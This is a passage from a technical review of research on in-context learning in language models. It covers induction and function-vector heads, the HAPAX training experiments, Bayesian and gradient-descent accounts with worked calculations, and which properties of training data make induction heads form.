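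At first, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this problem and removed the top heads on each score, up to 20% of all heads. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test, but when removing induction heads, they spared any that were in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups mattered about equally.

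The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are chosen by their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are chosen only by their attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the effect of removing them on 19 others.

They also looked at eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

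Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. Some heads might learn induction first because it is easy, then replace it with a better mechanism. Or these heads might perform both induction and the function-vector role, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

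Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads therefore can't have produced the early gains, which is some evidence that induction heads did. But observing ordinary training can't show whether the copying stage was necessary.

### Training a model to copy less

To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with a method called HAPAX, which leaves out of the loss any token that completes a two-token sequence already seen in the same context window.

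In "Vela Quist smiled and Vela Quist", for instance, the model would be trained to predict the second "Vela" but not the second "Quist", because an induction head could predict that "Quist". The model still reads the tokens it isn't trained to predict.

The method reduced copying but didn't eliminate it. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens doesn't fully explain the drop, because a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still copied with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

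They then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples each. They also trained a stricter version that ignored both exact matches and near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space in front.

| | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left out of the loss | None | 31.7% | 52.5% |
| Drop in random repetition | – | 66% | 89% |
| Average accuracy, standard test | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
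| Average accuracy, correct answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Tasks better than ordinary, standard test | – | 13 of 22 | 7 of 24 |
| Tasks better than ordinary, correct answer excluded | – | 26 of 28 | 16 of 26 |

The last two rows count only tasks with a statistically significant difference. In the standard test, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it did better on 26 of 28 tasks.

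Excluding the answer from the examples, as the second test does, can make them misleading. When the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, the only examples left have the wrong label for the review being tested. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. This difference probably reflects how readily each model copies labels more than how well it works out tasks.

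But excluding the answer makes almost no difference when there are many possible answers, and the HAPAX model also did well on such tasks. It averaged about 40% on antonyms, synonyms, plurals and past tenses in both tests, compared with about 30% for the ordinary model. It was also ahead on word translation, though both models did poorly, at 6.1% and 4.3%. These results are better evidence that abstractive learning doesn't depend on strong copying.

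With the correct answer excluded, the stricter version beat the ordinary model on 16 of 26 tasks, but its average was lower because its losses were larger than its gains. On plurals, it scored 23.9%, compared with the ordinary model's 63.9%. It was better at translation and about as good at naming capitals, despite being almost unable to copy. Since it ignored more than half of all tokens, its weaker results could come from less practice at copying or from missing other useful training.

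The results were clearer for a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters. With the correct answer excluded, HAPAX averaged 30.3% and the other model 18.4%, and HAPAX was better on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant. Even these models are small and have low accuracy on many tasks, and learning that needs a larger model or more complex reasoning might develop differently.

### Heads that copy meanings

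To translate a word, a language model has to use information about the word from the prompt without copying its exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models do this with concept induction heads, which are separate from the ordinary "token induction heads" that copy one token at a time.

To tell them apart, the researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put a word after a string of random tokens, then repeated the string, so that the word should come next. At the position just before the repeated word, they patched the output of one head into a run where the first half of the prompt had different tokens. If this made the later token "ax" more likely, and not just "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. The heads found this way tend to attend to the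 last token of a word, where models usually gather its meaning.

They then removed each group of heads in turn from Llama 2 7B and had the model read a list of ten words and produce a matching list. Without its concept heads, it became much worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy exactly. Without its token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words with either group removed, presumably because the other group was enough. Two other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B.

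Without its token heads, Llama 2 also paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. It changed "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line expression with nearly the same meaning.

Concept heads make Olsson and colleagues' idea of approximate copying more plausible. They can help when the prompt contains the meaning of the answer, as in translation, but they still can't produce "Cairo" by themselves.

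### Is copying the foundation of in-context learning?

Heads that copy exact tokens do not account for all in-context learning. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them barely affects few-shot accuracy as long as the function-vector heads are left in place. The copying heads remain important for repeating text, and so for the token-loss difference.

The claim that models need a copying stage before they can learn anything more abstract is harder to rule out, though HAPAX makes it less likely. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely. Yet the model still developed function-vector heads and concept heads, and learned to do abstractive tasks at about the same point in training, so strong induction heads can't be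 necessary for all of this.

Weak ones might be, since the HAPAX model never entirely lost the ability to copy. The first version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) concluded that copying was "not essential" for learning abstractive mechanisms, but the later version says only that the developmental link between the two is weaker than previously thought.

Previous-token heads, the first step of the induction circuit, may also matter for reasons other than copying. Disabling two of them reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero, while the HAPAX models were less dependent on any one of these heads. Knowing which token came before is useful for many things, including putting together words that span several tokens. Some of the apparent importance of copying circuits could therefore come from these other uses.

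This means a model can do more with a prompt than repeat or recombine what is in it. Function vectors suggest a different limit, since a vector can only trigger what the later layers can do. They don't show whether those layers can carry out a rule that didn't appear in training.

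## Is in-context learning gradient descent or Bayesian inference?

Induction heads and function vectors are parts of a model that use the prompt. Some researchers describe what these parts compute as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt as evidence about which task to perform. Others describe it as gradient descent, in which the model fits a small predictor to the examples as it processes them, without changing its own weights.

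Either account can be true alongside an account of the circuits. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the steps and hardware it uses to do so. For example, the models that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains used induction heads to approximate Bayesian prediction.

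The two accounts suggest different limits on what a prompt can teach.

### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a model predicts the text of a biography better if it infers that the document is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that few-shot learning is the same kind of inference. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers that each name is followed by a nationality and answers "Polish".

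Let D be the examples, x the query, y the answer and t a possible task. In a slightly simplified form, the prediction is:

P(y | D, x) = Σ_t P(y | x, t) P(t | D)

P(t | D) = P(D | t) P(t) / Σ_s P(D | s) P(s)

The first line averages the tasks' answers, weighting each by the task's probability given the examples (its posterior). The second line is Bayes' rule, where P(t) is the task's probability before any examples (its prior).

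Take the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 6 =" and suppose that only two tasks are possible. In ordinary addition, the writer gives the correct sum 98% of the time and a sum that is one too high 1% of the time. In the add-one task, those percentages are reversed. Ordinary addition starts out 999 times as probable. Each sum that is one too high is 98 times as likely under the add-one task, so it multiplies the odds by 98:

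| Examples seen | Odds, add-one to ordinary | Posterior of add-one | Probability of answering 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 98 to 999 | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 9,604 to 999 | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 941,192 to 999 | 99.9% | 97.9% |

If the add-one task had a prior of zero, its odds would stay at zero after any number of examples. The model would treat every wrong sum as an error and keep answering 14.

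A model doesn't have to have seen a task in training to infer it. If its prior covers "add k" for every whole number k from −100 to 100, it could infer k = 37 from a few examples, even if that value never appeared in training. So the limit depends on whether the model has learned a list of tasks or a broad family of them.

Real prompts also differ from ordinary text. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a model trained on ordinary text assigns low probability to the joins between examples. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the right task still outweighs the wrong ones if each example provides more evidence about the task than the joins obscure. The weight of each wrong task relative to the right one then shrinks roughly as exp(−cn), where n is the number of examples and c is positive. In the addition example, which has no such joins, c is ln 98,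 or about 4.6.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks that generated the training data, and that the prior covers the whole family. The limit on new tasks is therefore built into the assumptions.

Xie and colleagues trained models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which token follows which. The models got better at few-shot prompts as the examples became longer or more numerous, but they failed on prompts from five new random concepts. A Stanford AI Lab blog post accordingly describes in-context learning as "locating" concepts that the model acquired in training.

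But five concepts are a very narrow training set, so the failure is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the web. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that a model could handle some new concepts by recombining what it knows, for example by applying a familiar operation to an unfamiliar subject.

Their results also show that models can predict the next token about equally well but differ in how well they use examples. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention heads, had nearly the same loss on held-out documents (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer got 81% of few-shot answers right and the LSTM got 96%.

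### Why next-token training rewards using the context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that improvement in context is a mathematical consequence of predicting tokens well. The argument has four steps:

1. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at each position.
2. The expected loss is lowest when, at every position, the model gives the true probabilities of the next token given everything before it.
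3. The average loss at position n then equals the uncertainty that remains after the earlier tokens, h_n = H(X_n | X_1, …, X_{n−1}), where H is entropy.
4. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, h_{n+1} ≤ h_n, because an extra token of context can't increase the average uncertainty.

The inequality holds even when more context brings no improvement. For example, flips of a coin with a known bias are no easier to predict after a thousand flips than after one. Predictions improve when the context reveals structure in the data, and data from mixed sources often has such structure. Text from the web comes from many languages, subjects and authors, and the start of a document helps to identify them.

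Suppose each training sequence is a series of flips of one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. Before any flips, the best prediction is 50% heads, with a loss of 0.69 nats. After one head, the posterior probability of the first coin is 90%, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The average loss falls to 0.47 nats, and with more flips it approaches 0.33, the loss for someone who knows which coin it is.

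This is the same Bayesian formula, with coins as the tasks. Any model that minimises the loss must match the formula's predictions, whatever its architecture. When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial sources, the loss at each position approached the calculated curve. They also trained models on a mixture of two sources, one about a Mr Dursley and one about a Mr Wonka. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, showed the same sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads. Different mechanisms can therefore produce this ability when it lowers the loss on the training data.

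A model's performance on one task also depends on the other tasks in its training data. If it has learned about many biased coins, its loss on a fair coin rises at first, because the first few flips look like evidence of bias.

Riechers and colleagues restrict the argument to sequences drawn from the training distribution and call behaviour outside it an open question. The guarantee covers average loss, which is closer to the token-loss difference than to few-shot accuracy. It may not cover a prompt made up of unrelated examples.

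### Learning a function from examples

The gradient-descent account grew out of experiments that used numbers instead of words. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer prompts of the form x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), ..., ending with a new x. Each x was a list of 20 random numbers, and f multiplied them by 20 hidden weights and added the results. Every training prompt had new weights, so the transformer had to infer them from the examples.

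With 20 examples, enough to determine the hidden weights exactly, the model's squared error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 40 examples, it was 0.0006. Least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, has an error of 0 in both cases.

The transformer was doing something more like estimating the function than picking the closest of the about 32 million functions it was trained on. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of those would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times larger than the transformer's. However, their model had 9.5 million weights and was trained only on such problems.

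### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how a single attention layer could do part of this estimation. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here the weights belong to a small linear model, ŷ = w · x, which the transformer never represents explicitly.

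Its error on N examples is:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)²

Starting from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives:

w = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i

The updated model's prediction for a query x_q is therefore:

ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

Now take a linear attention head, which uses the dot products of queries and keys directly instead of turning them into weights that add up to one. Its output is:

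o = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

Suppose each example occupies one position, which holds both x_i and y_i. If the head's weights set the query to q = x_q, the keys to k_i = x_i and the values to v_i = (η/N) y_i, then o and ŷ are the same expression.

For a calculation by hand, let the rule be y = 3x, with examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a query of 4 and a learning rate of 0.2. Gradient descent gives w = (0.2/2) × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The attention head adds one term for each example:

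0.1 × 3 × (1 × 4) + 0.1 × 6 × (2 × 4) = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

The correct answer is 12, so one step gets halfway. In the full construction, each layer performs one step. The first layer also subtracts the new prediction for each example from that example's y, leaving errors of 1.5 and 3. A second layer can fit those errors, which adds 3 to the prediction and brings it to 9. A third brings it to 10.5.

A linear model can't fit a curve in x. But if the feed-forward layers first turn x into features m(x), the attention layer can fit a linear model to those features, and that model may describe a curve in x.

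### What the small models compute

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

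The match with gradient descent was looser in more realistic models. Trained models with several layers outperformed ordinary gradient descent run for as many steps as the model had layers, and behaved more like a modified method that also transforms the inputs at each step. Models with standard softmax attention still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

Placing x and y at the same position is also unrealistic, since in a real prompt they are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model learned to combine them in its first layer and then matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer of the induction circuit similarly combines information from neighboring tokens.

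Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best describes in-context learning changes with the model's size. On problems with eight inputs and no noise, one-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

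These results also connect the two accounts. Suppose that the hidden weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ² and the answers contain noise with variance σ². The best Bayesian estimate is then:

w = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X holds the inputs, Y holds the answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². When Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of the weights, the penalty that best described their large transformer changed in line with the formula. The transformer's predictions were Bayesian, regardless of how it computed them. Gradient descent is one way to compute such predictions, since with no noise it reaches the least-squares solution if it starts from zero and runs for enough steps.

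The internal evidence doesn't yet show which steps the transformer takes. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small network to read the transformer's activations, and recovered XᵀY around layer 7 and the estimated weights around layer 12. But XᵀY is the sum Σ y_i x_i, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need. According to Zhou and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that transformers improved at the rate of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

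### The dispute over language models

A regression model trained only on examples is likely to develop a method for fitting them, but a language model learns from text and may do something entirely different. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* makes this objection and adds that the hand-built weights have properties that real models' weights lack.

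Von Oswald and colleagues can reply that training found weights matching their construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this reply by proving that one linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent on this kind of problem. But both results concern linear attention and regression, so they don't answer the objection about language models.

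More direct tests compare giving a language model examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it, or training its weights, on the same examples. Dai and colleagues (2023) proposed that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning. Their claim is stronger than von Oswald and colleagues' because it involves the model's own weights, not those of a small predictor inside it.

The order of the examples is one problem for the gradient descent explanation. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) gave LLaMA 7B eight news articles labelled by topic, in different orders. Its next-token probabilities varied much more with the order than they did after fine-tuning with any of three versions of gradient descent. The effect of order also faded with more fine-tuning, which has no equivalent in a prompt.

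The order of examples still affects accuracy in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) tested 15 models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-5 Nano. When the same examples were reordered, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. For most models, this was nearly as large as the effect of choosing different examples.

The linear-attention construction has the same problem, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The addition example does too, since the odds come out the same in any order. But order carries information in real text, so Bayesian inference about real text can depend on it. In Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, each token affects the next, and reordering four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

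Another problem for the gradient descent account is that information flows differently in the two processes. A transformer computes each layer before the layers above it. Fine-tuning sends the error backwards from the output, so the change to a lower layer depends on the layers above it. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) calls the transformer's one-way restriction layer causality and proposes a version of gradient descent that satisfies it by updating each layer separately. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper also found flaws in Dai and colleagues' measures and baselines, and only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent.

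Layer causality is evidence against implicit fine-tuning of the whole model, but not against von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where information only moves upwards and each layer improves the prediction of the one below. Language models could therefore still learn in context this way, but this is largely untested. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) still described the relation between in-context learning and gradient descent as debated.

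### Prompts as temporary weight changes

*Learning without training* (2025) makes a different comparison, between adding a prompt and changing the weights of a feed-forward layer. Let a_0 be the vector that enters this layer when the model sees only the query, a_D the vector when it also sees the examples, and W the layer's first weight matrix. Then:

W a_D = (W + ΔW) a_0, where ΔW = W (a_D − a_0) a_0ᵀ / |a_0|²

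If all of these were single numbers, with W = 2, a_0 = 1 and a_D = 1.5, the layer would compute 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without the examples, a weight of 3 would give the same result, so the prompt has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3. *Equivalence of context and parameter updates in modern transformer blocks* (2025), by Munn, Gonzalvo and Dherin, applies the same idea to newer architectures.

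The equation is exact, which avoids the objection that the comparison is only approximate. But it would also hold for a model with random weights that learns nothing from its prompt. And because a_0 depends on the query, a different query generally needs a different ΔW. Researchers can use the equation to describe any effect of a prompt as a weight change, but they need other evidence to show that the change is useful.

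In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a more restrictive equivalence between adapting a model's parameters and adapting through context. For squared error, a linear output and fixed features, both amount to kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of the examples' answers. The weights depend on how similar the inputs are, as measured by the model's features. This calculation, too, can be read as either Bayesian inference or optimisation. The fixed-features condition matters most for the limits of emergent capabilities because the features come from training.

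### What each account predicts about unfamiliar tasks

The accounts give different predictions when a prompt is unlike the training data. Suppose that a model trained on rules of the form y = wx, with w between −5 and 5. A Bayesian predictor has a prior that covers exactly this range and allows for a little noise. A gradient-descent predictor uses the earlier learning rate of 0.2. Each prompt has two examples and a query:

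| Prompt | Correct answer | Bayesian | One gradient step | Many gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3x: (1, 3), (2, 6), query 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| y = 30x: (1, 30), (2, 60), query 4 | 120 | About 20 | 60 | 120 |
| y = 3x, larger inputs: (3, 9), (6, 18), query 12 | 36 | 36 | 162 | Grows without limit |
| y = x²: (1, 1), (2, 4), query 4 | 16 | About 7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The Bayesian predictor fails on y = 30x, however clear the examples are, because its prior excludes any w above 5. Gradient descent has no such limit, so with enough steps it finds w = 30. But its learning rate suits inputs of a certain size, and it overshoots on larger ones. Neither method can learn y = x² unless its features include x².

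Garg and colleagues' transformer was more like gradient descent in this respect. Tripling the hidden weights raised its error with 40 examples to only 0.03, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. This doesn't prove that the transformer used gradient descent, because other approximate methods could also be tuned to the size of the inputs.

Nobody can write down a language model's prior. If the model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, a supporter of the Bayesian account can always say that its prior was broad enough, so the account rules out very little unless researchers specify the prior in advance. The obvious choice is the list of tasks in the training data, but models trained on enough different tasks can do better than that list allows. When Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on only 10,000 functions, it was nearly as accurate on new ones, although predicting with the best of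 the 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5.

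## Which properties of the training data produce in-context learning?

Garg and colleagues trained their transformer only on worked examples, so it isn't surprising that it learned to use them. Language models also learn in context, even though the books and web pages they are trained on rarely look like that. Much of the research into why began with Chan and colleagues, who suspected that ordinary language has statistical properties that make models more likely to use context.

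A property of the training data is sufficient for in-context learning if training on data that has it reliably produces the ability. It is necessary if the ability doesn't appear without it. It is accelerating if the ability appears either way, but sooner with it. An experiment can establish any of these only for the kind of model and data it used.

### Bursts, rare classes and changing meanings

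Chan and colleagues used 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. Each character was one class, and in their basic set-up it kept the same label throughout training, so a model could always answer by memorising labels. But in some sequences, which they called bursty, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could instead copy the label from a matching example. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label wouldn't work. The other sequences used random characters, so the examples seldom helped.

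They then varied four properties, all of which have counterparts in language:

| Property | Example in language | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | A character's surname fills one novel and appears in few other books | The share of training sequences that were bursty |
| Many rare classes | Most words in a dictionary seldom appear in print | The number of characters, from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 with rotated and flipped copies |
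| Changing labels | "Bank" means a lender in one document and the side of a river in another | The number of possible labels per character, with only one used in any given sequence |
| Variation within a class | "Doctor" and "physician" express the same idea | The pictures of each character, from a single image to noisy copies to 20 people's handwriting |

Increasing any of these improved in-context learning. More burstiness, more classes and more variation also weakened in-weights learning. The effect of variation surprised the researchers because variation makes the pictures harder to recognise, but it hampered memorising more than matching.

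Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary in this set-up. Changing labels and variation strengthened the effect.

Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never beat chance on the in-context test. But Xie and colleagues' LSTM, also a recurrent network, used examples better than their transformer did, so the failure seems specific to this task.

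The experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that a model can apply a procedure from training to new content, but not that it can learn a new task. The test characters were new, so the results are evidence against the idea that models only draw on examples from training, as Chan and colleagues concluded. However, the labels in the test were familiar, and so was the procedure of finding a similar picture and copying its label.

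### How a model keeps both kinds of learning

In these experiments, models that were good at using context were bad at remembering labels, and vice versa. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues wondered whether the difference was that all their characters had been equally common, whereas a few words make up much of any text. They therefore switched to a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of a class depends on its rank x, from most to least common:

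P(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

When α is 0, all classes are equally common. When α is 1, the second most common class appears half as often as the most common, and the third most common appears one-third as often. With 12,800 classes and α at 1, the ten most common classes supply about 29% of the pictures, and the rarer half of the classes supply only 7%.

With α at 0, the model used context well but remembered no labels. At 1, it still used context well and also remembered the labels of the ten most common classes. Larger values weakened in-context learning, and at 3, three classes made up 97% of the data. The model did not memorise the rare classes at any value of α.

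Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

### A race between memorising and matching

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the main results in a much simpler network, with two attention layers of one head each and a small classifier on top. The inputs were points scattered around the centre of each class instead of pictures. The network became good at using context when an induction head formed.

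To check that the induction head was responsible, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. One controlled how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other controlled how strongly the query attends to a match. With the classifier, this model reproduced all the effects of the training data.

Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions, memorisation and an induction head, independently and at different speeds. Either one can reduce the loss to almost zero, which leaves few errors from which to learn the other. More classes and more variation slow memorisation. Burstiness speeds up learning of the induction head because each sequence has more examples that match the query. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) also attributes a shift away from memorisation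 to differences in learning speed.

The race also explains the Zipfian result. The network soon memorises the most common classes, but it keeps making mistakes on the many rare ones until an induction head forms. After that, it makes few mistakes on any class, so it stops memorising. If the distribution is too steep, rare classes contribute too little to the loss for an induction head to form.

Reddy also trained the network on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences of new classes with random labels. The network learned both to memorise and to use context, even though the ordinary classes were all equally common. In these small models, then, a Zipfian distribution can be sufficient for both kinds of learning, but it isn't necessary.

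Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, put numbers on part of the race. They studied a two-layer attention-only transformer that predicts the second token of a pair. The model can memorise the usual partner of a common token, or it can find the pair earlier in the text and copy. It learns to memorise first. This reduces the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, that reaches the induction circuit. The share that remains is:

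share = f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

Here f_r is the proportion of rare tokens, for which the model has no memorised partner, and f_v is how often a common token has a different partner from usual, such as "Isaac" followed by "Asimov" instead of "Newton". If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 5% of the time, the induction circuit gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the gradient it would get if the model had memorised no partners.

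If both quantities are zero, the circuit gets almost no gradient, so in this model at least one must be above zero for the circuit to form once memorising is complete. Increasing either one makes the circuit form sooner. Musat and colleagues also prove that burstiness multiplies the gradient. If the relevant pair appears three times in the context instead of once, the induction circuit gets about three times as much gradient, as long as unrelated pairs greatly outnumber the relevant ones.

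The proofs explain how the data could favour induction, but they assume idealised conditions, such as perfectly distinct token vectors and rare tokens that get a new vector in every sequence. The sizes of the effects may differ in a language model.

### Repeated word pairs in text

Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer language models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens from the web. To detect induction heads, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. No induction heads formed when the model could see 16 tokens or fewer at a time.

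This could be because short windows contain few repeated word pairs. To test this, the researchers fixed the window length and varied the proportion of training passages that contained at least one repeated pair. More repetition led to higher scores, and when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The amount of repetition affected how fast the heads' scores rose after they started to form, but had no clear effect on when they started.

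A further experiment separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is how often a token that appeared earlier in the passage appears again. Reliability is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as last time. If 10 of every 100 tokens have appeared before in the passage, and 3 of those 10 are followed by the same token as last time, the frequency is 10% and the reliability is 30%.

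The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, with 60 combinations of frequency and reliability, and trained a model on each. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough. A formula fitted to the results gives the reliability at which the predicted prefix-matching score reaches 0.5:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

A reliability of about 16% is enough when the frequency is 90%. The required reliability rises to about 37% at a frequency of 10% and to about 89% at 1%.

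Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 30%, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a head that copies is wrong 90% of the time at 10% reliability.

Finally, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on fully artificial languages to find out which other properties matter. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Other measures did show partial induction. Such heads always formed at the same levels when each token depended on the previous one.

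In these small models, induction heads therefore required both repetition and dependence between neighbouring tokens, and the two were sufficient if the repetition was frequent and reliable enough. A Zipfian distribution and groups of tokens with similar behaviour, such as nouns, mattered only in borderline cases. When repetition had a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, only the artificial language with both a Zipfian distribution and such groups produced induction heads.

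### Predicting when induction heads form

For ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when induction heads start to form from two training settings. One is the batch size B, the number of sequences that the model processes before each update to its weights. The other is the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of training tokens needed is:

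N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, this gives:

N ≈ 573,800 × 5.74 × 13.93 ≈ 46 million tokens

Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads start to form after about 2,800 updates. The Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. With those settings, the formula gives a starting point of about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. With larger batches and longer contexts, the heads start to form after more tokens but fewer updates.

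The formula fits 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no detectable difference. The correlation somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts depend on how many tokens go into each update. In a stricter test, the formula was used to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, and its predictions mostly explained 80–90% of the variation.

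Batch size and context length mostly affect when heads form, although none form if the context is very short. The formula describes models trained on ordinary text and has no term for the data, so there is no reason to expect the same constant for text with much more or less repetition.

In other experiments, induction heads formed later when contexts were longer. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) used a recall task in which the context is a list of pairs and the model must supply the partner of one item. Training time grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the list made learning take nearly five times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts.

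Aoyama and colleagues think the results are compatible. In the recall task, a longer context mainly makes the right pair harder to find. In ordinary text, it also provides more repeated pairs and more tokens per update, which seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

### Tracing induction heads to particular documents

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training passages that contribute most to induction heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if training gave one passage slightly more weight. Normally the result is the model's loss on some text. Here it was a measure of how well a particular head does induction, and the calculation covered only that head's weights:

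influence = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the loss on passage z, f measures the head's behaviour, and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the head's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss, which affects how far the weights would move. The exact calculation requires too much computation for a language model, so the researchers approximated H⁻¹.

The most influential passages were highly repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX (markup languages for data and scientific documents), code, database rows, and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". In the smallest model, the top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence.

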